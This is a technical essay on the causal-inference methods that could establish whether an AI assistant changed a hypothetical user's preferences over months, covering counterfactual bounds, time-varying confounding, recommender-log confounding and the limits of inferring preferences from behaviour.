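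Rank preservation means that people's answers would fall in the same order with or without the assistant. That is hard to believe. Suppose that, without the assistant, a shy man who finds typing easier than talking would answer 3 and a woman who distrusts her friends would answer 5. With it, he might answer 8 and she might answer only 6. The trial cannot detect this change in order, because it records each person's answer either with the assistant or without it, never both.

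A constant effect, in which the assistant adds the same number of points to everyone's rating, is a special case of rank preservation. Holland notes that researchers can partly check this assumption by comparing average effects across subgroups. If the averages differ, the assumption is false, and if they agree, it may be plausible, though effects could still vary within each subgroup.

One could also assume that a person's two outcomes are statistically independent, so that Nora's preference with the assistant gives no information about what she would prefer without it. The probability of necessity is then 0.6, the share of people without the assistant who prefer the friend. But lasting traits can affect both outcomes. Someone who finds it embarrassing to confide in people, for example, is probably more inclined than average towards the assistant in both cases.

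A weaker assumption is that the two outcomes are positively associated. Wu and Wang cite work which found that this assumption is often reasonable and can narrow the limits considerably. In the 60/40 trial, it means that the share of people with the same preference either way is at least as large as it would be if the outcomes were independent, so at most 36 per cent were moved towards the assistant. The probability of necessity then lies between one third and 0.6. That range is easier to defend when judging Nora's complaint than the exact figure of one third, which holds only if the assistant put nobody off.

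### From one answer to a six-month path

So far the outcome has been a single answer at the end, but the baseline path is a sequence of preferences. Suppose researchers record every month whether each person prefers the assistant or the friend. Over six months there are 2⁶ = 64 possible paths with the assistant and 64 without it, which makes 4,096 possible pairs. A perfect trial shows how common each path is in each arm. To work out how common each pair is, researchers would need another 63 × 63 = 3,969 numbers that the trial doesn't provide, compared with one for a single yes-or-no answer.

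In principle, one can treat each whole path as one value of a single outcome and apply limits designed for outcomes with many values, such as those in *Probabilities of Causation with Nonbinary Treatment and Effect* (2022). But the assumptions become harder to state because paths, unlike ratings, have no obvious order. For example, it is unclear whether a path that rises early and falls back should rank above or below one that rises late. Assuming rank preservation would therefore require either inventing an order or making a separate assumption for every month.

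The uncertainty builds up, as a small example shows. Suppose a person's rating either rises by one point each month or stays the same, and the chance of a rise is 60 per cent with the assistant and 40 per cent without it. The rating of Omar, another user, rose in all six months, from 1 to 7. For any one month, the chance that his rating would not have risen without the assistant is between one third and 1, as in the trial.

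If the causes of a rise in one month are also independent of those in every other month, the expected number of Omar's six rises that would not have happened without the assistant lies between 2 and 6. That range is 4 points wide, compared with two thirds of a point for a single month. The probability that none of the six would have happened without the assistant lies between (1/3)⁶, or 1 in 729, and 1. If the months can be linked, for example because the same temperament affects all of them, the range for the expected number widens to roughly 1 to 6.

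The data do show that the chance Omar would have followed exactly the same path without the assistant is at most (0.4/0.6)⁶, or about 9 per cent, even if the months are linked. His path would therefore very likely have differed, but the data don't show whether it would have differed in one month or in all six. They can determine even less about quantities that combine two histories, such as the value of six months with the assistant, judged by the preferences of someone who never had it.

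### Dawid's objection

Perhaps statisticians should not ask questions that data cannot settle. Dawid (2000), in *Causal Inference without Counterfactuals*, points out that nobody can observe counterfactual outcomes or check assumptions about them, even though conclusions may depend on those assumptions. He considers counterfactual arguments "unnecessary and potentially misleading" for predicting what a treatment will do. To choose between two actions, a decision-maker needs only the distribution of outcomes under each, without knowing how the two outcomes would be related in the same person.

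Dawid supports this with a principle he calls Jeffreys's Law, under which models that no observation can tell apart should lead to the same inferences. The three populations in the table are such models, so by his principle nobody should draw a conclusion from the trial that is true in one of them and false in another. This rules out any exact figure for the number of people the assistant moved.

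Designers can accept this objection for many purposes. The natural shifts reward, for instance, uses only the distribution of preferences under the baseline policy. Nora's complaint, however, is about what caused something that has already happened to her.

Pearl (2000), in *The Logic of Counterfactuals in Causal Inference*, replies that counterfactuals are as testable as scientific laws. Ohm's law implies what the voltage across a resistor would have been had the current been different, and engineers can test the law even though they cannot run two currents through it at once. Similarly, Pearl interprets the claim that an aspirin relieved someone's headache as a prediction about how likely that person is to benefit from aspirin next time. Researchers can test this prediction by following people through many headaches.

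He adds that the test requires the person's characteristics to stay the same over time. That may be reasonable for headaches, but it cannot hold for Nora, because the disputed effect is a change in her characteristics, and she cannot go through the first six months again.

Pearl also argues, against Dawid, that if conclusions about counterfactuals have no practical consequences, it does no harm that they depend on untestable assumptions, and if they do have consequences, those consequences provide a test. Nora's complaint seems to be an exception. Whether she receives compensation may depend on the verdict, but nothing that happens afterwards will show whether she would have come to prefer the assistant anyway.

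Pearl argues more convincingly that people cannot ask such questions at all without counterfactual language. He compares Dawid's restriction to banning division so that nobody divides by zero. Without counterfactual language, Nora could not state her complaint precisely, and nobody could have worked out that the probability lies between one third and 1.

Dawid himself has worked on limits of this kind. In *Bounding the Probability of Causation in Mediation Analysis*, Dawid and Musio (2014) apply Pearl's definition of the probability of necessity to a court case about one exposed person, Ann, and note that evidence can typically provide only limits on that probability. *Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators* (2019) describes such limits as the best inference available without additional information. The two camps are therefore closer than their arguments suggest on what a trial can establish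 about one person's past.

Pearl and Dawid still disagree sharply about how to make decisions. Pearl and his colleagues have proposed that doctors should also consider what would have happened under the treatment they did not give. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call this proposal "dangerously misguided", and in *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023) Dawid calls Pearl's analysis "utterly meaningless".

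If the outcome is survival, as in Wu and Wang's example, the middle column of the table describes a treatment that saves 50 people in every 100 and kills 30, so survival rises from 40 to 60. A doctor who counts a death caused by the treatment twice as heavily as a death it prevents would score the treatment at 50 − 2 × 30 = −10 and withhold it, and 20 more people in every 100 would die. *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) argues that when the outcome is death, more people will generally die under the policy that a counterfactual approach selects.

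Mueller and Pearl countered with an example in which only a counterfactual analysis seemed able to detect a harmful treatment. According to *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024), they had used the relevant non-experimental data in only one of the two analyses they compared. When both analyses use the same information, they always give the same result about whether there is harm. Dawid's objection is therefore strong for a decision about whether to release an assistant, but weaker against a complaint about the past, where the parties disagree about the counterfactual.

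Pearl's approach assumes that hidden facts about people and their circumstances fully determine how they would respond to each treatment. In *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, Beckers (2025) agrees with Dawid that such facts need not exist, but with Pearl that counterfactuals can still be meaningful. Even if someone knew every cause of Nora's preference, her answer without the assistant might still be a matter of chance. In that case, her answers with and without the assistant would be independent once all the causes were fixed. If nothing apart from the assistant influenced people's preferences, the probability of necessity would be 0.6.

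People do differ in hidden ways, so that figure is not available in practice. Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, prove that allowing for chance does not by itself change the limits, which remain one third and 1 for the trial. But it allows assumptions that a deterministic model excludes. One such assumption is that everyone, whatever their hidden traits, has at least a 10 per cent chance of giving either answer, both with the assistant and without it. Under that assumption, Watson and Beckers' formula puts the probability of necessity for Nora between 45 and 85 per cent.

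Chance alone would move some people in each direction and leave others where they were. This excludes the two extreme populations, so the range narrows at both ends. The trial can rule out figures that are too high, but it cannot show that 10 per cent is right. If responses do involve chance in this way, there is no single path Nora would have followed without the assistant, only a set of possible paths, some more likely than others.

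## When the system's choices depend on the user's state

A flawless trial would identify how the average user's preferences develop without the assistant, but not how Nora's would have developed. Companies and outside researchers often have no such trial, only a log of what people wrote and how the assistant replied. Those replies depended on the people who received them.

The assistant's replies to Nora both depend on her state and affect it. When she writes late in the evening that she has nobody to talk to, the assistant tends to give a companion-style reply, which offers sympathy and invites her to say more. She may then find it easier to write again the next evening than to phone her friend. A few weeks later she is more isolated, her messages show it, and she gets companion-style replies more often.

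The same loop can occur within a single conversation. Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, imagine a study that assigns an uncivil chatbot to a 40-year-old therapist and a 22-year-old internet troll. The therapist soon steers the exchange towards civility, while the troll replies with an insult and the hostility escalates. The same chatbot produces very different conversations because of who the two people are, which probably also affects the attitudes the study measures afterwards. These differences can grow over months. According to *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026), people who start with the same personalized chatbot may have functionally different ones after hundreds of exchanges.

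### A fall that looks like a rise

The feedback loop between the system's choices and the user's state can make a treatment appear to do the opposite of what it does. In an invented example, half of an assistant's users are isolated when they start, and the system gives companion-style replies mostly to them.

| | Isolated users | Other users |
|---|---|---|
| Share who get companion-style replies | 90% | 10% |
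| Prefer the AI after companion-style replies | 70% | 10% |
| Prefer the AI after ordinary replies | 80% | 20% |

Of every 100 users, 50 get companion-style replies, and 45 of these are isolated. The share of these 50 who come to prefer the AI is 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 10 = 64 per cent. Only 5 of the 50 who get ordinary replies are isolated, so their share is 0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 20 = 26 per cent. Companion-style replies therefore seem to raise the share by 38 percentage points.

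Yet companion-style replies lower the share who prefer the AI by 10 points in both groups, perhaps because the replies encourage some people to ring a friend. If everyone got companion-style replies, 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 10 = 40 per cent would prefer the AI. If everyone got ordinary replies, 50 per cent would. The simple comparison is wrong by 48 points because most people who got companion-style replies were isolated, and isolated people tend to prefer the AI whichever replies they get.

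### Controlling for a variable that the treatment changed

Controlling for isolation works in this example because isolation came before the replies. Over six months, isolation and replies can affect each other. Nora's isolation in March affects the replies she gets that month, so an analyst has to take it into account, but it may also be a result of the replies she got in February.

Suppose the analyst compares only people who are equally isolated in March. If February's companion-style replies led people to phone their friends less, and the resulting isolation made them prefer the AI, the comparison leaves out that part of the replies' effect. The two groups being compared may also differ in shyness, even if they were alike in February. People who became isolated after ordinary replies did so for other reasons, such as shyness, while some of those who had companion-style replies became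 isolated because of the replies.

Leaving out March isolation is no better, because it confounds the effect of the March replies. *Chapter 24 Time-varying confounding*, from a set of Oxford lecture notes, describes this dilemma, in which a regression must either omit the intermediate variable and be confounded or include it and block a causal path.

Hernán and Robins show how large the error can be with a hypothetical trial of 32,000 people with HIV. People may receive a drug in each of two months, and the drug has no effect on anyone's final health score. A coin toss decides who gets it in the first month. In the second month, people with a high CD4 count, a measure of immune strength, have a 40 per cent chance of getting it, and people with a low count have an 80 per cent chance. The drug raises some people's counts, so the count is both a result of the first treatment and a cause of the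 second.

| | High count in month two | Low count in month two |
|---|---|---|
| Drug in month one | 8,000 people, average score 76 | 8,000 people, average score 44 |
| No drug in month one | 4,000 people, average score 84 | 12,000 people, average score 52 |

Within each cell, people who got the drug in month two have the same average score as people who did not. But people who got the drug in both months score 13.3 points lower than people who never got it. Comparing only people with the same count still leaves a gap of 8 points at both levels, although the true effect is zero.

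The 8 points come from differences in immune strength that the count doesn't capture. At either count level, the treated people were less healthy to begin with. Some of those with high counts reached them only because of the drug, while untreated people reached them without it. Treated people whose counts stayed low despite the drug tend to have especially weak immune systems.

Research on AI companions can run into the same problem. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), which surveyed people twice, found that those who used companion chatbots more had lower well-being at the second survey. Its regressions control for human social support measured at the second survey, but the study's full title links companion use to lower well-being "through lower human interaction". If chatbots reduce contact with other people, controlling for social support measured afterwards removes part of their effect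 from the estimate and may make heavier and lighter users less comparable.

### Adjusting one step at a time

In 1986 James Robins published a method that avoids both errors, now called the g-formula. Let A₁ and A₂ be the treatments in months one and two, and let L be the person's state between them. If everyone received treatments a₁ and a₂, the average outcome would be

E[Y(a₁, a₂)] = Σ_l P(L = l | A₁ = a₁) · E[Y | A₁ = a₁, L = l, A₂ = a₂]

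The first factor is how common each state is among people who had the first treatment. The second is the average outcome for people with that state and both treatments. In the HIV trial, half of the people treated in month one had high counts, so the average under continuous treatment is 0.5 × 76 + 0.5 × 44 = 60. A quarter of the untreated had high counts, so the average without treatment is 0.25 × 84 + 0.75 × 52 = 60. The difference is zero, which is the correct answer.

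The formula works because it adjusts for the count only when estimating the effect of the second treatment, while allowing the first treatment to change how many people have high counts. To apply it to the assistant, an analyst would first estimate how many people are isolated in March after each kind of February reply, then how many people with each history and each kind of March reply prefer the AI.

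The baseline policy can also depend on the user's state. To estimate the average path under last year's version of the assistant, the analyst replaces a₂ with the kind of reply that version would give to someone in state l.

Hernán and Robins give three conditions for using the formula. Consistency means that people who happened to receive a series of replies have the outcomes they would have had if someone had imposed that series on them. Sequential exchangeability means that, among people with the same recorded history, the reply at each step does not depend on anything else that affects the outcome. Overlap means that people with each history have some chance of receiving every reply being compared.

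### Whether the log contains every confounder

No data can confirm sequential exchangeability, because the same records could arise with or without a hidden common cause. The assumption still seems easier to justify for an AI system than for a doctor, who may notice something about a patient and never write it down. An assistant's reply depends only on its instructions, the messages, any stored memory and some random draws, all of which the company can log.

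In practice, analysts may not use everything in the log. *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (Merkov, Rohde and colleagues at the advertising company Criteo, 2025) shows how routine engineering creates confounding even when a company has recorded everything. In one example, a recommender uses two facts about each user to choose what to show. The team decides that the second fact isn't worth the engineering effort and trains the next model on the same day's log without it. But that fact had influenced both what people saw and what they clicked, so the new model attributes some of that fact's influence on clicks to the recommendations.

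In a simulation, the click rate fell on the day this model ran, then recovered once the training log came from a system that no longer used the second fact. When the simpler and fuller systems instead ran side by side in an A/B test and both learned from a combined log, the simpler system stayed confounded for as long as the test ran. Giving each system its own log solved this but left each with less data. Separate teams can also confound each other's models, for instance if one predicts clicks and the other predicts sales from a different set of facts.

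These simulations show how the problem arises, but not how often it occurs in real systems or how much harm it does. The same thing could easily happen with an assistant. Suppose last spring's version took into account how late at night people wrote, and an analyst now studies that period using only an isolation score, even though the company also has the message times. People who write at 3 a.m. may have received different replies and may also have been more likely to come to prefer the AI.

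When people choose the treatment themselves, their reasons may not be in any log. In *Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2022) tested how much this matters for four Twitter features: personalized push notifications, personalized emails, the algorithmic timeline and a filter for low-quality notifications. For each feature, Twitter had randomly assigned some users to go without it. The others had it by default but could turn it off, and between 1 and 10 per cent did.

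The researchers set aside the group without the feature and compared people who kept it with people who turned it off, as an analyst without an experiment would have to do. They tried a plain comparison, matching, regression and weighting. Regression and weighting used twelve facts about each account, such as its age, its number of followers and its privacy settings. They then compared the results with those of the experiment.

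The experiments showed that three of the four features, the notifications, emails and timeline, increased the time people spent on the platform, but all four methods estimated a decrease. The methods correctly estimated that the fourth feature, the quality filter, reduced how often users blocked strangers, but they overestimated the effect by a factor of 2.5 to 5. Each comparison involved millions of users, so chance cannot explain the errors. After weighting, the groups were similar by the usual standard on almost all twelve facts, so an analyst would not have found the problem with a routine check.

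People who change their settings are unusual, and twelve facts about an account leave out a great deal. The feature may also have partly caused some of these facts, such as the total number of tweets. The study therefore doesn't test how well the g-formula works with a rich record. But it does give a strong reason to distrust simple comparisons between heavy users of an assistant and other people, since they also chose how much to use it.

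Milli and colleagues call the underlying difficulty a "Catch-22". Platforms give people choices partly because nobody has an adequate model of what each person wants. But an observational study has to account for everything that influences both the choice and the outcome, which requires much of the same knowledge.

### When isolated users always get the same replies

Adjustment requires overlap even when every confounder is recorded. Another way to adjust, equivalent to the g-formula, is to weight each person by one divided by the probability of the treatment they received. In the 90 and 10 per cent example, each isolated user who got ordinary replies counts ten times. A sample of 10,000 users includes 500 such people, enough to estimate their 80 per cent figure to within about 4 points. If the system gave companion-style replies to 99 per cent of isolated users, only 50 such people would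 remain, each counting a hundred times, and the margin of error would be about 11 points.

If the system gives companion-style replies to 100 per cent of isolated users, the log has no isolated users who received ordinary replies. It shows that 70 per cent of isolated users prefer the AI after companion-style replies, but the figure after ordinary replies could be anything from 0 to 100. If everyone got ordinary replies, the share preferring the AI would be between 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 20 = 10 per cent and 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20 = 60 per cent. If everyone got companion-style replies, it would be 40 per cent. The effect of companion-style replies is therefore between a fall of 20 points and a rise of 30, and adding more users of the same kind would not narrow this range.

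Regression software would probably still produce a single number. If the analyst assumes that companion-style replies affect everyone equally, the 10-point fall among other users also applies to isolated users, and the estimate is −10 points. That estimate is correct in this example, but the log would be the same if 40 per cent of isolated users preferred the AI after ordinary replies. In that case, companion-style replies would raise the overall share who prefer the AI by 10 points.

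A system that personalizes more consistently therefore leaves less evidence about its effects. Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same message can get different replies, but almost all of them may be companion-style. A company could deliberately vary the style, which would amount to an experiment.

The problem grows with the length of the history. Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) illustrate this in the preprint of *Causal Inference out of Control* with avocado sales in US regions from 2015 to 2018. They sorted prices and sales into high and low, then tried to estimate the effect of price on later sales while adjusting for earlier sales. With one earlier period, each sales level occurred with both high and low prices. With nine, there were 145 different sales histories, and 73 of them, making up about 26 per cent of the data, never coincided with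 a high price.

Nobody else has had the same six months of conversations as Nora, so an analyst who adjusts for every word has nobody to compare her with. A short summary of those conversations, such as an isolation score, makes comparison possible but may leave out a confounder. Including more history therefore often makes one condition of the g-formula easier to satisfy and another harder.

Treatments made of text cause the same problem. Zhang, Wang and Dhillon (2024) study the effects of people's edits to a model's drafts in *Causal Inference for Human-Language Model Collaboration*. Most sequences of words have no chance of occurring as an edit, so they instead estimate the effect of shifting an edit's style, for example by making it more formal. Treating "companion-style replies" as one treatment similarly improves overlap, but the label may cover both replies that encourage Nora to phone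 her friend and replies that discourage her from doing so.

An assistant's log also contains no data on people who have never used the assistant. Researchers may be able to use it to compare different ways of replying, but they need further assumptions or outside data to estimate how people's preferences would have developed with no assistant.

### Habit and stable differences

Someone who confided in the assistant yesterday is more likely to do so today. Perhaps yesterday's conversation helped form a habit, or perhaps this person has always found typing easier than talking. Any estimate of what would have happened without the earlier conversations depends on which explanation is right, because only a habit would make today's behaviour an effect of yesterday's. In 1981, the economist James Heckman studied the problem of telling these explanations apart.

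Suppose half of all users confide in the assistant on Monday. On Tuesday, 68 per cent of them do so again, compared with 32 per cent of the others. If everyone is alike and Monday's conversation creates a habit, preventing it would lower a person's chance of confiding on Tuesday from 68 to 32 per cent. But the same figures arise if preventing Monday's conversation would have no effect on Tuesday, and half of all users have an 80 per cent chance of confiding on any day while the other half have a 20 per cent chance.

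Records for Wednesday could rule out the simplest kind of habit, in which only the previous day matters. Among people who confided on both Monday and Tuesday, about 76 per cent would confide again on Wednesday if stable differences between people explained everything, compared with 68 per cent under the simplest habit. But if the chance of confiding today can depend on the entire past, habit can reproduce any pattern that stable differences produce, even if everyone is alike. Separating the two explanations requires an assumption about how habits work or some variation that comes from outside the person.

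In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, first posted in 2025, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) model the choices of about two million US Netflix users among 7,000 titles over 35 days. In their model, a viewer's current preferences depend on what they have watched, and any title Netflix recommends gets a bonus to its appeal. To separate this bonus from taste, the researchers use random variation that Netflix introduces so that its recommender can learn. They assume that once they account for the information the recommender uses, the remaining variation in what people see is unrelated to what they would have watched anyway.

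This variation also helps the researchers study habit, because people are more likely to watch a title that the recommender happened to show them, and the researchers can then follow what they watch next. Films and series also end, and viewers then have to find something new even if their tastes have not changed.

Targeted viewers who see a recommendation watch the title more than average viewers who do not see it, and just over half of that gap comes from the targeted viewers' existing interest in the title. In a simple comparison, that part would look like an effect of the recommendation. The researchers also ran an experiment that made some categories of titles more prominent and others less so. The model's predictions of how viewing would shift between titles had a correlation of 0.86 with the results.

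The experiment supports the model's account of how people switch between titles, but it doesn't directly test how their tastes develop. Zielnicki and colleagues say they are more interested in modelling changes in preferences than in separating habit from stable differences. Their model gives two viewers with the same history the same preferences, even if one always loved crime dramas and the other came to love them through Netflix's recommendations. It is well suited to predicting what people will watch next under a different recommender, but much less suited to judging whether Netflix changed their tastes.

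### Using shocks from outside

In the published version of *Causal Inference out of Control*, Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) prove that ordinary logs can sometimes identify a platform's effect even if its actions follow a fixed rule with no randomness. Let x_t be what a user consumes in week t, such as hours of video in each category, and let u_t be what the platform recommends. Their model is

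x_t = f(x_{t−1}) + g(u_{t−1}) + ξ_t

u_t = h(x_t) + r(u_{t−1})

Consumption depends on last week's consumption, last week's recommendations and an outside shock ξ_t, such as a news event. Recommendations depend on current consumption and on the previous recommendations. The preprint calls the quantity of interest the steerability of consumption, which is the average change in next week's consumption if someone replaced recommendation u with u′:

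S(u, u′) = E[x_t | do(u_{t−1} = u′)] − E[x_t | do(u_{t−1} = u)]

In this model it equals g(u′) − g(u).

A simple case shows why the platform's memory matters. Suppose consumption follows x_t = a·x_{t−1} + b·u_{t−1} + ξ_t, and the platform uses only the current state, always setting its recommendation to u_t = x_t. Then x_t = (a + b)·x_{t−1} + ξ_t, so only the sum a + b can be estimated from the log. If that sum is 0.8, consumption may persist entirely by itself (a = 0.8, b = 0) or mostly because of the recommendations (a = 0.2, b = 0.6).

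Now suppose the platform also uses last week's recommendation level, so that u_t = x_t + 0.5·u_{t−1}. Two people both watch 4 hours this week, but their recommendation levels last week were 4 and 8, so this week's levels are 6 and 8. If the second person watches on average 1.2 hours more than the first next week, b must be 1.2/2 = 0.6.

The general theorem requires shocks in two consecutive weeks. Last week's shock leads the platform to recommend different things to different people. This week's shock brings some of those people to the same level of consumption, so researchers can compare them. The platform must also be responsive, meaning that changes in consumption affect its later recommendations and can lead to any of the recommendations being compared. One shock is generally not enough, although it can be in a linear model if researchers observe a longer history.

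These assumptions are demanding. The shocks must be independent of each other and, in the general theorem, able to move consumption to any level. A shock must also affect later consumption only through the recorded consumption and the recommendations. To test how much a short memory matters, Cheng and colleagues simulated users whose ratings depended on their last three recommendations. When the recommender kept learning, adjusting for only the latest rating gave an estimated average rating of 4.74 for one topic, against a true value of about 4.76. The estimate was less accurate when the recommender had stopped updating.

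The theorem applies to consumption because a platform can record it, but researchers have to infer preferences from behaviour. Suppose Nora and Omar both spent three evenings with the assistant this week, but Nora received bad news last week and wrote much more than usual. The assistant still gives her more companion-style replies as a result. If she writes more than Omar next week, it may be because of the replies or because she is still upset about the news. The number of evenings doesn't measure how upset she is, so two people with the same number are not necessarily comparable.

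Even a correct estimate of steerability would not show whether the assistant changed Nora's preferences. She might spend more evenings with it because her friend is on holiday, but still prefer talking to the friend.

### How strong hidden confounding would have to be

Because analysts can't prove that they have recorded every confounder, they can ask how strong a hidden one would have to be to overturn their result. This is called sensitivity analysis. In its simplest form, suppose a hidden trait raises the chance of preferring the AI by δ, whichever replies a person gets. If a share p₁ of people who get companion-style replies have the trait, compared with a share p₀ of similar people who get ordinary replies, the trait changes the apparent effect by

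bias = δ · (p₁ − p₀)

In the 90 and 10 per cent example, controlling for isolation gave a fall of 10 points. A hidden trait could account for all of it if δ · (p₁ − p₀) = −0.10. For instance, some people may tell the assistant everything but write so matter-of-factly that they get ordinary replies. Suppose this trait raises the chance of preferring the AI by 25 points. If 60 per cent of people with ordinary replies have it, but only 20 per cent of those with companion-style replies, then 0.25 × (0.20 − 0.60) = −0.10, and companion-style replies would have no effect.

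Whether such a trait is plausible is a matter of judgement, but a known confounder offers a comparison. Isolation raises the chance of preferring the AI by 60 points and is 80 points more common among people who get companion-style replies, so it creates a bias of 0.6 × 0.8 = 48 points. A hidden trait that created about a fifth as much bias would be enough to erase the 10-point fall, so that result is fragile. A 40-point fall would be much harder to attribute to a hidden trait. It is risky to assume that hidden confounders are weak, since at Twitter three of the four estimates still had the wrong sign after controlling for twelve facts.

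Repeated treatment makes the result more fragile. If hidden confounding biases the estimated effect of each month's replies by 2 points in the same direction, and the monthly effects add up, the six-month estimate is wrong by 12 points. Sensitivity analysis of this kind also does not restore overlap. When all isolated users get companion-style replies, the range from a 20-point fall to a 30-point rise remains even without hidden confounding.

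Recent chatbot studies include narrower checks. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalized language models, added people's reported use of other chatbots to its statistical models. The same effects of the experimental conditions were statistically significant with and without this addition, which is reassuring about that one measured factor. *Living with AI Companions* replaced chatbot use at the second survey with simulated values for times between the two surveys. The association between use and well-being remained negative in all six of its models, so it doesn't seem to depend on exactly when the researchers measured use. But if someone's marriage broke down between the surveys, that might have both made them unhappier and led them to use a chatbot, and changing the date at which use is measured would not reveal this.

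## Inferring preferences from what people do and say

Researchers cannot observe Nora's preferences even on the path she actually took. They have to infer them from a log of her choices and perhaps some survey answers. They would have to do the same for people without the assistant, so a mistaken inference can look like an effect of the assistant even when exposure is not confounded.

Suppose that in January Nora took 20 per cent of her personal problems to the assistant and the rest to her friend, and that by June she takes 80 per cent to the assistant. To interpret the change, researchers need a choice model, an assumed rule linking a person's current preferences to what they choose from the options shown. A common one is the logit rule, also called Boltzmann rationality, under which people usually choose what they value more, but not always:

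P(assistant) = e^a / (e^a + e^(q·f))

Here a is how much Nora values talking to the assistant, f is how much she values talking to her friend, and q is how likely she thinks her friend is to answer the phone. With f fixed at 4, at least three changes would produce the June figure.

| | Value of the assistant (a) | Chance that the friend answers, as Nora sees it (q) | Actual chance | Problems taken to the assistant |
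|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 2 | 85% | 85% | 20% |
| June, if her preference changed | 4.8 | 85% | 85% | 80% |
| June, if her belief changed | 2 | 15% | 85% | 80% |
| June, if her options changed | 2 | 15% | 15% | 80% |

If the percentages come from a questionnaire, she may also have changed what she counts as a personal problem. Perhaps in January she counted only 10 serious matters, and took 2 of them to the assistant. In June she also counted 30 small worries of a kind she had always taken to the assistant. Her answer would then rise from 20 per cent to 80 per cent (32 out of 40), even though she used the assistant exactly as before.

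These explanations are observationally equivalent, which means they give the same probability to everything in the data, but they imply different behaviour in other circumstances. Once Nora knew that her friend was easy to reach, she would go back to 20 per cent if her belief or her options had changed, but stay at 80 per cent if her preference had. Her circumstances would also be different without the assistant, so researchers who choose the wrong explanation can predict the wrong baseline path.

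### Filling the gap with assumptions about beliefs

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys two fields, one in economics and one in machine learning, that infer preferences from sequences of choices. Both usually model people as weighing immediate rewards against the later ones they expect. Even with only two situations and two actions, such a model has nine unknowns: four rewards, four probabilities of what happens next, and one number for how heavily the person discounts the future. A perfect record of behaviour supplies only two numbers, the probability of choosing the first action in each situation.

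For example, Nora may ring her friend every Sunday because she enjoys the calls, or because she wants the friendship to last and thinks the calls keep it going. Either motive would explain the calls. If her friend moved to the next street and the friendship no longer depended on the phone, the two motives would lead to different behaviour.

Economists often fill the gap by assuming that people's beliefs are correct. In the table, this assumption would make Nora's false belief about her friend look like a change in preference, because an analyst who used the true 85 per cent would conclude that a had risen from 2 to 4.8. Where researchers know what people want, they can infer beliefs instead. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players in which researchers assumed that servers want to win the game and inferred their beliefs about how the direction of a serve affects their chances.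 This method would not work for Nora, because researchers can't assume they know what she wants from a conversation about her marriage.

Observing people in more than one environment also helps. According to Rawat and Rust, if actions lead to sufficiently different results in two environments, researchers can recover a rational person's rewards up to a constant. But the person has to want the same things in both. January and June can be Nora's two environments only if her preferences stayed the same in between, and the researchers are trying to find out whether they did.

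### Armstrong and Mindermann's argument

So far, we have assumed that Nora chooses sensibly given what she believes. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It describes a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. Observers see only the behaviour, π = p(R).

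Any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because a planner (the process that turns a reward function into behaviour) can ignore the reward and produce that behaviour regardless. Nora may confide in the assistant because she wants to, or she may want to talk to her friend and keep failing to do it. Watching her in more situations does not help, because she could be failing to act on her preferences in each of them.

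Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that a preference for simplicity, which usually leads scientists to reject contrived explanations of this kind, does not rule them out here. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Once a program describes Nora's behaviour, it needs very little more code to add that she wants nothing and simply behaves this way, or that at every moment she wants exactly what she does. A realistic account needs much more code, to specify details such as how strongly she puts off difficult calls and when. Adding little more than two minus signs to any account also reverses it, so that she wants the opposite and is equally bad at getting it.

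The argument that realistic accounts are always longer is partly informal, as Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge, and depends on using a reasonable programming language. The reversal is harder to dismiss. Everyone would reject the idea that Nora hates the assistant and uses it by mistake every night, but their reason would be an assumption that people are fairly good at getting what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call such beliefs "normative assumptions" and argue that nobody can derive them from behaviour alone. They hope a few of them, with enough data, will be sufficient to infer preferences.

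### How far modest assumptions go

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tested that hope in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019). Their example is a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. An observer who assumes that people make only random errors cannot tell whether the student underestimated the work or wanted to finish even later.

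The researchers assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. That is not enough by itself, since someone could be consistently wrong about everything. They therefore also assumed either that people are close to optimal or that observers know what people want in some of the tasks. They simulated agents with various biases, such as short-sightedness and overconfidence, moving around a grid towards rewards, and trained a neural network to learn how each agent planned.

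The results were mixed. Learning the bias could work better than assuming the wrong one, but the network planned imprecisely, which reduced accuracy by more than learning the bias improved it. For Nora, the assumption about similar tasks may be the weaker part of the method. Researchers know what she wants when she looks for the cheapest train, but how she plans a journey may reveal little about how she deals with loneliness.

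A wrong assumption about how someone reasons can badly distort an estimate of their preferences. In the simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021), wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality harmed the inference far more than the differences between kinds of irrationality did. One simulated person could see only a few steps ahead and settled for a small nearby reward, and an observer who assumed normal foresight concluded that the distant reward could not be much better. Similarly, if Nora thinks only about tonight's comfort, an observer who assumes she has weighed the future of her friendship will underestimate how much she cares about the friendship.

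*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows that, in the worst case, small errors in the assumptions about how a person reasons can cause large errors in the inferred preferences. When actions vary continuously, one can construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose inferred preferences are badly wrong. But this person would have to behave oddly at exactly the actions that the researchers happened to record.

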